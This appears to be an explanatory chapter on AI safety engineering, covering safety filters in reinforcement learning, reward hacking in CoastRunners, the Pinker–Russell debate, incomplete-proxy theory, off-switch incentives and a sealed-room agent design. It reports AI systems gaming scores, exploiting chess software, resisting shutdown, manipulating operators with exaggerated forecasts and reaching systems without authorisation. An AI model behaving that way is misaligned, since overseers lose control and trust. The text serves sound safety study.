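With a small penalty for corrections, the controllers relied on the filter so heavily that they could barely follow the path without it. Their training had never included the results of their own uncorrected commands. A penalty of 10 removed this dependence on average, although scores without the filter varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50. Every version, including those with the stronger penalty, broke the limits when the researchers removed the filter, though none did in tests with it on.

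Adding the filter only in service caused a different problem. The controller kept proposing commands that would cross the boundary and the filter kept correcting them, so the drone jerked back and forth, which engineers call chattering. The researchers measured chattering by how quickly the commands to the rotors changed. It was 16.4 for controllers trained with neither filter nor penalty, 7.5 for those trained with the filter and a correction penalty of 1, and 3.8 with the filter and a penalty of 10. Training without the filter but with the best penalty for breaking a limit also reduced it, to 4.7.

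The difference in final score was also small. The best filter-trained controllers earned 214.1 points and the best unfiltered ones 210.3, with standard deviations of about 14. The stronger argument for training with the filter is that it prevented nearly all violations during training. The few that remained came from limits the researchers had softened so that the filter could always find a solution. Filtered training also needed far fewer steps to reach a good score, although each step took about five times as long to compute.

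The researchers then flew a real Crazyflie with controllers trained in simulation, testing each version in five flights with the filter on. Controllers trained with neither filter nor penalty averaged 263.5 out of a possible 375, and those trained with the filter and a correction penalty of 1 averaged 316.1. Controllers trained without the filter but with a fixed penalty for breaking limits averaged 311.7 and gave smoother commands.

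The filter's guarantee was weaker on the real drone because it depends on an assumed maximum difference between the predicted and actual motion. The researchers measured differences of up to 0.127 but set the maximum at 0.052 because the larger values were outliers. An outlier can still push a real drone over a boundary.

### When a filter costs no performance

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that blocking actions during training need not reduce the reward a learner can eventually earn, although many researchers have assumed that it must. Their theorem applies to a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged. An action counts as safe if the machine can still avoid failure indefinitely after taking it.

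The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and corrects every other policy so that it becomes safe. The best filtered policy must therefore earn exactly as much reward as the best safe policy. A learner that is free to take dangerous shortcuts may still earn more.

The theorem also requires that training starts from a safe state, that the filter never changes, and that the same filter stays on once the machine is in service. It doesn't cover how long training will take. A filter that also blocks some safe actions still keeps the machine safe, but the learner loses whatever reward those actions would have earned.

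Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a simulated three-wheeled car. In one, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it earned more reward for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. They compared two approximate filters with CPO and with SAC, an ordinary learning algorithm. SAC was trained without a penalty, but each episode ended as soon as the car broke a rule. They trained each method five times.

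One filter checked each action by simulating it and then simulating a fallback policy for a set number of steps. If the car could reach a safe state, such as a standstill, the filter allowed the action. No violations occurred with this filter in either task. The other filter used a neural network to estimate whether the current state and action were safe. Some violations occurred with it, but fewer than with CPO or SAC.

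Both filtered learners matched or exceeded the final reward of the other methods. On the circle, the learner with the simulating filter also learned faster and earned clearly more reward than the rest. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered learner rewarded for speed repeatedly crashes into the wall, so preventing those crashes leaves more time for useful practice. The benefit was smaller on the goal task, where the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway.

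These results are stronger evidence for the principle than for its use on real machines. The simulating filter predicted the car's motion with the same kind of simulator the car drove in, and no real machine has such an accurate model. The walls and pillars also stayed in the same place, unlike the obstacles in Safety Gym.

Two recent designs learn the filter as well. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a competitive game and uses the same filter during training and deployment, so each policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. When the policy proposes an unsafe action, the filter searches for the nearest one it classifies as safe, and uses a learned fallback if it finds none.

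*FAITH* (2026) trains the filter alongside the policy and puts no safety term in the reward. It keeps records of earlier unsafe and borderline situations so that the filter doesn't forget them as the policy changes. This makes the method usable where nobody can write down a model in advance, but the theorem by Oh and colleagues no longer strictly applies during training, because the filter keeps changing. The unsafe records also have to be collected, and a simulator is the obvious place to do it.

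### A boat that circled for points

All these methods prevent actions or outcomes that someone has identified as unsafe. They don't help when a learner earns a high score through ordinary moves without doing the job. A well-known example is a program that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

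The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which a designer adds to guide the learner towards a distant goal. Such a reward can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that it depends on the change in some measure of progress. For example, a boat could gain a point for every metre it moved closer to the finish and lose one for every metre it moved away. A full circle would then earn nothing, provided later rewards were not discounted.

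Restricting the controls would not have solved the problem. The boat circled with the same steering and throttle it needed for racing, so a lower top speed would also have slowed the race. With a shield against collisions, the boat might have circled without hitting anything. Closing off the lagoon would have worked only if someone had known about it beforehand, and the learner might then have found another group of targets. The elevator was easier to fix because its harmful behaviour needed more acceleration than the job did.

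OpenAI suggested having the program learn from human demonstrations or asking people to judge its behaviour, since almost anyone playing the game would try to finish the race. It also considered inferring a sensible reward from many similar games, but warned that a program trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant where the stakes are higher.

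Ray and colleagues discuss a related criticism, that constrained learning moves the problem of specifying what people want without solving it. Someone still has to write the cost function, and may leave something out. They reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements just as they can learn rewards, and that a prohibition is often easier to reuse than a goal. A rule against hitting people applies to a robot whatever it is assembling, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. This is a good reason to specify prohibitions separately, but the boat's designers had left out the goal of finishing the race, and a list of prohibitions would not have supplied it.

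## A dam controller and the dispute over more capable systems

A mistake like the one that kept a video-game boat circling a lagoon could be deadly in a controller that operates a dam. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that a common fear about AI is misplaced. He finds it absurd that an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam would flood a town because nobody told it not to. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whose argument about omitted variables explained the elevator's jolts, thinks such stories point to a real flaw in how engineers build AI. The transcript of their June 2020 debate appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential* (2020).

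Suppose the reservoir covers 5 km² and stands half a metre above its target, an excess of 2.5 million cubic metres. A controller scored on how soon the level returns to the target opens the gates fully, releasing 1,000 m³/s. Ignoring any inflow, the level reaches the target in 42 minutes. At 200 m³/s, the most the riverbanks downstream can hold, it would take about three and a half hours. Nothing in the score favours the slower release.

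Capping the gates at 200 m³/s would protect the town on most days. But if a storm brings in 800 m³/s, the reservoir rises by 43 cm an hour and uses up two metres of spare height in less than five hours. Water flowing over the top of an earth dam can wash it away, which would be far worse for the town than an early release. The right release depends on the forecast, the state of the dam and how quickly people can leave, so a fixed cap like the elevator's isn't enough. Someone has to specify which outcomes are worse than others, and Pinker and Russell disagree about how dangerous it is to get this wrong.

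### Cars with brakes

Pinker says the story requires two kinds of idiocy. The designers must give a system control of vital infrastructure without testing it, and the supposedly intelligent system must pursue one goal and ignore everything else. Even unintelligent machines serve several goals. A car is designed to get from A to B quickly, but it also has brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting", because the AI is brilliant enough to rewire brains but makes elementary blunders about what people meant. He regards balancing conflicting goals as part of intelligence, so he thinks engineers could not build an intelligent system without it.

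Russell objects to this use of "intelligent". If it means behaving as people would wish, an intelligent system is safe by definition, but nobody has explained how to build one. Engineers usually build an optimiser and give it an objective. An optimiser can have an accurate model of what people want without pursuing it. An elevator controller could predict exactly which passengers will fall and still brake at 5 m/s², because the prediction affects its braking only if falls affect the score. The same distinction between a system's model of the world and its objective appears in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the long-term safety of AI.

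Russell points out that Uber's software already serves several goals when it plans a trip to the airport. However many goals a system has, they combine into a single ranking of possible futures, and the system aims for the highest-ranked one it can reach. A designer might list a thousand things that matter and leave out a million they never thought of. At the dam, the designer might add a term for electricity sales and a heavy penalty for releasing more than 200 m³/s. None of the objective's three terms would cover how fast the flow changes, so the controller could still raise it from 10 to 199 m³/s within a minute, which might drown someone fishing from the riverbed.

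Russell is right that adding terms doesn't guarantee a complete objective, but this only partly answers Pinker's example of the car. Brakes are separate equipment, not a term in an objective, and the driver who uses them can see things that the engine doesn't measure. The example therefore supports independent equipment and human control more than objectives with many terms. It also assumes that people keep such equipment working, but Uber switched off the automatic emergency braking that came with its test car in Tempe.

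### Testing and click-through

Pinker expects engineers to test a system thoroughly before they give it control over anything. Russell's counterexample is Intel's Pentium chip, which went on sale with a flaw in its arithmetic circuitry that billions of test calculations had missed. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, would have found the flaw. A dam controller is harder to verify than a chip because the proof must also cover the river and the town, and Russell notes that control theory can provide such proofs for only a few simple kinds of system.

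Testing in simulation has the same weakness here as it does for self-driving cars. If the simulator doesn't include people fishing on the riverbed, the controller will pass the test no matter how suddenly it opens the gates.

Pinker argues that if the world is too complicated for testers to anticipate, it is also too complicated for an AI to master. The AI would have to learn by experiment, at the pace of physical events, and people would react in ways it could not predict. This is a good argument against the possibility of a nearly omniscient machine, and Russell agrees that some feared abilities are physically impossible, such as predicting what a person will say a century later. But a controller can flood a town just by opening a gate, and one that predicts badly may be more likely to do so.

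Russell's best evidence comes from much simpler software, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. They have no model of human beings, but they influence what billions of people read. Russell recalls Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, saying that someone would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked whether optimising click-through, the rate at which users click on what they are shown, counted. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago and, when asked why, said that it was the incorrect objective.

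The account is Russell's alone, but if accurate, it is a counterexample to the claim that competent people don't make this mistake. It also partly supports Pinker, because Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective, and the software couldn't prevent the change. Correction after the fact works when the harm builds up slowly and the system can't interfere, but a dam controller's first mistake might flood the town.

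They also disagree about the fossil fuel industry. Russell borrows an argument from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who treats the industry as an algorithm that maximises profit and has outwitted everyone else. Pinker's simpler explanation is that people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. The two explanations overlap, because damage that nobody pays for is missing from the industry's objective. The remaining dispute is over how much we can learn about a machine from a company, which consists of people and answers to courts and customers.

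Russell and Pinker had similar forecasts. Russell did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings. Pinker worried that exotic scenarios would draw talented people away from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. His concern about priorities is reasonable, but it does not give the designer of a dam controller a reason to ignore omitted variables.

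### The incomplete-proxy theorem

In the debate, Russell said that his argument about omitted variables holds under fairly general algebraic conditions. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell work out one set of conditions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using the model of an incomplete reward outlined earlier. A state of the world, s, consists of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, which measure the features a person cares about. The person's utility, U(s), rises with each number. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and C also rises with each number. Each number sᵢ has a minimum, bᵢ. The machine receives a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L numbers, and it keeps changing the world until its proxy score is as close as it can get to the maximum.

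If this process settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could score higher by reducing one of those attributes slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

A floor might be tolerable, but the main theorem gives a condition under which the outcome must be bad. For every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually brings utility down to that level or below, provided the floor on an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, a machine can optimise some incomplete proxies indefinitely while utility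 keeps returning to a tolerable level.

For the elevator, let t measure how quickly passengers arrive, c their comfort, and m the condition of the machinery, which wear reduces. All three start at zero. Suppose that U = t + c + m and that the possible states satisfy

eᵗ + eᶜ + eᵐ ≤ 3

The exponentials make each further improvement harder to achieve than the last. The starting state is already the best possible one, with a utility of zero. If comfort and machinery can each fall to −b, a controller scored only on time ends with

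t = ln(3 − 2e⁻ᵇ) and U = t − 2b

The last column of the table shows what happens if the designer adds comfort to the score but still leaves out wear:

| Floor for omitted attributes | Gain in t, time scored alone | Utility, time scored alone | Utility, time and comfort scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.82 | −1.18 | −0.45 |
| −2 | 1.00 | −3.00 | −1.28 |
| −5 | 1.09 | −8.91 | −4.19 |
| −10 | 1.10 | −18.90 | −9.19 |

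The gain in time can never exceed ln 3, or about 1.10, but the loss keeps growing as the lower limit on the machinery drops. Adding comfort to the score more than halves the loss, but the machinery still runs down to that limit. These figures depend on a made-up formula, and a real elevator's trade-offs may be gentler. Optimisation can also help at first. In the paper's example, a system that recommends online content raises utility and then lowers it.

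The paper doesn't discuss limits on actuators, but they fit naturally into its model as higher minimum levels for things like comfort. A cap on acceleration and jerk stops comfort from falling below a certain level, which is like moving from the bottom row of the table to the top. Wear builds up over many trips, much as MCAS's commands added up, so it needs a separate limit, such as a maximum number of starts per hour.

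The model assumes that every omitted attribute competes for resources with the ones in the score. This assumption weakens one of Russell's examples. He told Pinker that no list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, although people would be upset if a system turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimiser would do that only if the change raised its score or was a side effect of something that did. Land, water, electricity and people's time are at greater risk because they are useful for many purposes.

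### Changing the objective in time

One of the two remedies the paper considers is to make the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If the remaining attributes count the same in the proxy as in the person's utility, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. This is difficult because the machine must avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to let people replace the objective at regular intervals, or switch the machine off. This guarantees nothing by itself. In the worst case, the machine destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first review, so the best guaranteed result comes from switching it off immediately. The paper therefore adds an assumption that the machine is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only where this helps the proxy. People can then safely let it optimise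 the attributes that currently matter most, for a short time. The paper ranks attributes by their sensitivity,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources. In the elevator model, this equals e to the power −sᵢ. If t has risen to 0.5 and c has fallen to −1, their sensitivities are 0.61 and 2.72, so the owner should stop scoring time and score comfort instead. If the machine also leaves the unscored attributes unchanged, a suitable series of revisions leads to the best possible state.

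The machine must change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and must not prevent them from revising the objective. An elevator owner who reads complaints every month can probably meet both conditions. Monthly reviews are far too slow for a dam that can release 2.5 million cubic metres in 42 minutes. It is harder to guarantee that a capable system will allow revision, because pursuing a new objective usually leads to a worse result under the old one.

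### The broom and the cauldron

MIRI explains this conflict with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom runs a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The task is narrow, and extra water earns no extra points. But the program maximises its expected score, and the probability it assigns to the cauldron being full never reaches 100 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, another bucket still raises the expected score slightly, because the cauldron might have a leak. Flooding the workshop doesn't lower the score, so the broom keeps fetching water.

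This weakens one of the safeguards suggested earlier for the elevator, giving full marks for any trip under forty seconds. Unless the controller is certain to arrive in time, it has a reason to drive harder. Suppose a trip normally takes 35 seconds, but one in a thousand has a delay of more than five seconds. Driving harder cuts the normal time to 32 seconds, so only a delay of more than eight seconds makes the car late. If that happens once in two thousand trips, the expected score rises from 0.9990 to 0.9995, and the controller will choose the rougher ride. The designer could tell it to accept any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of arriving in time. MIRI calls the general aim "mild optimisation", and treats defining it precisely as an open problem.

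A narrow goal doesn't guarantee that a system will seek only limited influence, because that also depends on what the system can do to make success more likely. An elevator controller can only accelerate the elevator harder, and a cap on acceleration restricts that. A broom told to fill a cauldron might, if it could also spend money and send messages, order a second water supply and persuade people not to drain the cauldron.

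The broom also has a reason to avoid being switched off, since nobody would then refill a leaking cauldron. Mickey could give it full marks for suspending itself whenever he presses a button, but it would then have a reason to influence whether he presses it, depending on whether filling the cauldron or suspending itself is easier. MIRI describes a correction that makes the expected score the same whether or not he presses the button. The broom then has no reason to interfere with the button, but it also has no reason to keep it working. The system might accept a software update that deletes the button, or build a second agent that ignores it. At the time of the talk, MIRI had found no method that solved all these problems together.

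Pinker gave two counterexamples in the debate. His iPhone doesn't resist when he drops it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings. They show that not every complex system tries to survive, but MIRI predicts only that systems that plan will tend to stay in operation when this helps their task. The phone doesn't plan, and the bee's death helps protect the colony.

### An agent in a sealed room

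A system would have less reason to seek influence if nothing it did in the outside world could affect its score. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter design an agent around this idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and its only actions are short texts on a screen. The operator types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The work is divided into episodes, and the agent tries to maximise its reward only within the current one. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn nothing.

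The agent can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when the rewards for that episode are already fixed, so taking over a power station would not raise its score. Sacrificing something outside the room would not raise it either, unlike in the elevator model, where sacrificing comfort or machinery frees resources that improve the score.

The agent still has to learn how the world works, and it might learn something false. For example, it might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that someone outside could later change that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the truth does, but it gives the agent a reason to influence people outside.

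Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent prefer explanations that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. An explanation that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to βˡ, with β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. Tracking the outside world during an episode should take more memory than tracking the room alone, so the agent should come to reject explanations that involve tracking the outside world.

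They prove that the agent is "probably asymptotically unambitious", meaning that as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with an explanation that gives it no reason to influence the outside world. Another theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the agent's actions in some episodes, but less and less often. This second result matters because the first guarantee would be worth much less if the agent had to be useless to meet it.

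The proof depends on demanding assumptions:

| Assumption | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The true explanation of the world is among those the agent considers | The agent must consider so many explanations that no practical computer could run it |
| Accurate explanations that give it a reason to act outside need more memory than the truth | The evidence is suggestive: among better-performing programs on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the task |
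| No information leaves the room during an episode | The walls must block every channel, including unknown ones |
| Nobody tampers with the computer | The proof offers no protection if someone does |

The guarantee also applies only in the long run and gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent won't know enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans until well after it has learned that opening the door ends its reward.

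Even an agent with no reason to influence the outside world can affect it through what the operator remembers. The agent earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure less dangerous because people can experiment until the method works, for instance by asking the agent for the best argument against its earlier proposal. They also consider that the agent might threaten to cause harm outside unless it gets a high reward. They answer that it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing. This defence depends on the operator recognising a threat, so it doesn't protect against an operator building a dam from a convincing but faulty design.

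A dam controller couldn't work under these conditions because it has to affect the river during the episode. Scoring each hour separately would remove much of the controller's reason to make long-term plans, but it would also remove any reason to avoid a flood that reaches the town two hours later.

### Acting through people and software

Pinker argues that even a power-seeking AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation, because it would need people to build its processors, supply its electricity and connect it to machinery. But people routinely cooperate with useful systems without intending to give them power. According to the accident theory, a system's harm is limited to the power people put directly in its control. This claim helps a designer only if someone can list what that power includes.

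Suppose the dam's gates have a cap of 200 m³/s, but an engineer raises it whenever the controller forecasts a severe storm. The forecast is then an indirect actuator. If training rewards the controller only for returning the water to its target quickly, forecasts that exaggerate the rain may earn more than accurate ones, because the engineer then allows a faster release. The controller can learn to exaggerate without a model of the engineer, by trying different forecasts and repeating the ones that led to high scores. This is strategic misalignment, as in the imagined fleet of cars that learned to empty themselves.

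The dam's owner could fix this by training the forecasting program separately, for accuracy alone, and having the engineer check its output against rain gauges. The same fix is harder to apply to a system that answers questions, writes emails and schedules repairs, because people act on the messages they read and no designer can list everything they might do.

Software has a similar problem. Permission to run programs is a single entry on a list of actions, but it covers everything the computer's access rights and network connections allow, so it is harder for an engineer to measure and cap than the range of a motor command. Other people may also change those rights later without consulting the designer.

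Even simple programs have found actions that nobody listed. MIRI describes how Bird and Layzell used a basic search program to evolve an electronic circuit to produce an oscillating signal. The resulting circuit used tracks on the circuit board as a radio, picked up a signal from the test device and replayed it. The experimenters had not thought of the tracks as an antenna, so a simulation of the circuit would probably not have revealed the trick. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites a more recent experiment in which researchers told language models to win against a strong chess program. The models often exploited flaws in the software around the game instead of winning by legal moves.

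In 2026, AI agents being tested reached outside systems without authorisation. This complicates Pinker's advice to test a system before giving it control over anything, because a test can cause real harm if its boundaries fail. Testers need to check those boundaries before testing begins, using people or tools that don't rely on the agent's own reports.

### How much optimisation is too much

If designers can neither complete the objective nor list every action, they could limit how hard they optimise the system, as Maier and colleagues propose for general-purpose AI. They first argue that a trained system almost never satisfies its objective exactly, because its network can represent only some behaviours, its training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best solution. Its behaviour can therefore differ from what the designer wanted even if the written objective is perfect.

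They connect this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Let M be the measured score, G the true goal, and ξ = M − G the difference between them. They build on recent mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka to consider what happens when training favours only the highest values of M. If extreme values of G are more common than extreme values of ξ, high scores mostly reflect real quality and optimisation stays useful. As extreme values of ξ become relatively more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

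Suppose a company tests 10,000 elevator controllers, whose true times for a trip range from 14 to 16 seconds, and keeps the one with the shortest measured time. If the timer is accurate to a tenth of a second, the winner will be close to the fastest. But if ten of the controllers trigger a fault that takes ten seconds off the reading, those ten will take the top ten places. If slamming the doors triggers the fault, the company has selected a controller that slams doors, and testing another 10,000 would probably find more like it.

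Maier and colleagues argue that designers of general-purpose AI can't know in advance when optimisation will become harmful, because nobody can write down the true goal as a formula. They consider harm a plausible default, since the score leaves out so much. They also expect capable systems to resist correction and acquire resources, because doing so helps with many goals, and conclude that unlimited optimisation risks an irreversible loss of control. They suggest stopping training early or restricting the model's size.

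The argument gives a good reason for caution, but several of its steps are uncertain. The mathematical results cover particular families of probability distributions, and nobody has shown that general-purpose AI belongs to one of the harmful families. Maier and colleagues cite philosophers who dispute that capable systems will inevitably seek resources and self-preservation, but they also cite a survey that finds popular arguments against the danger unconvincing. Imperfect training could also reduce the harm in some cases, because the theorem on incomplete proxies assumes that the machine gets as close as possible to the highest proxy score. A system that stops well short of that score may leave comfort and machinery in a tolerable state.

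It is also unclear how early to stop training if nobody can locate the breaking point. An elevator company could track something outside the score, such as passenger falls, and stop training when falls increase while trip times keep improving. Even if it stopped too late, the drive's limits on acceleration and jerk would restrict how rough the ride could get. An AI system that acts through software and people has no comparable physical limit.
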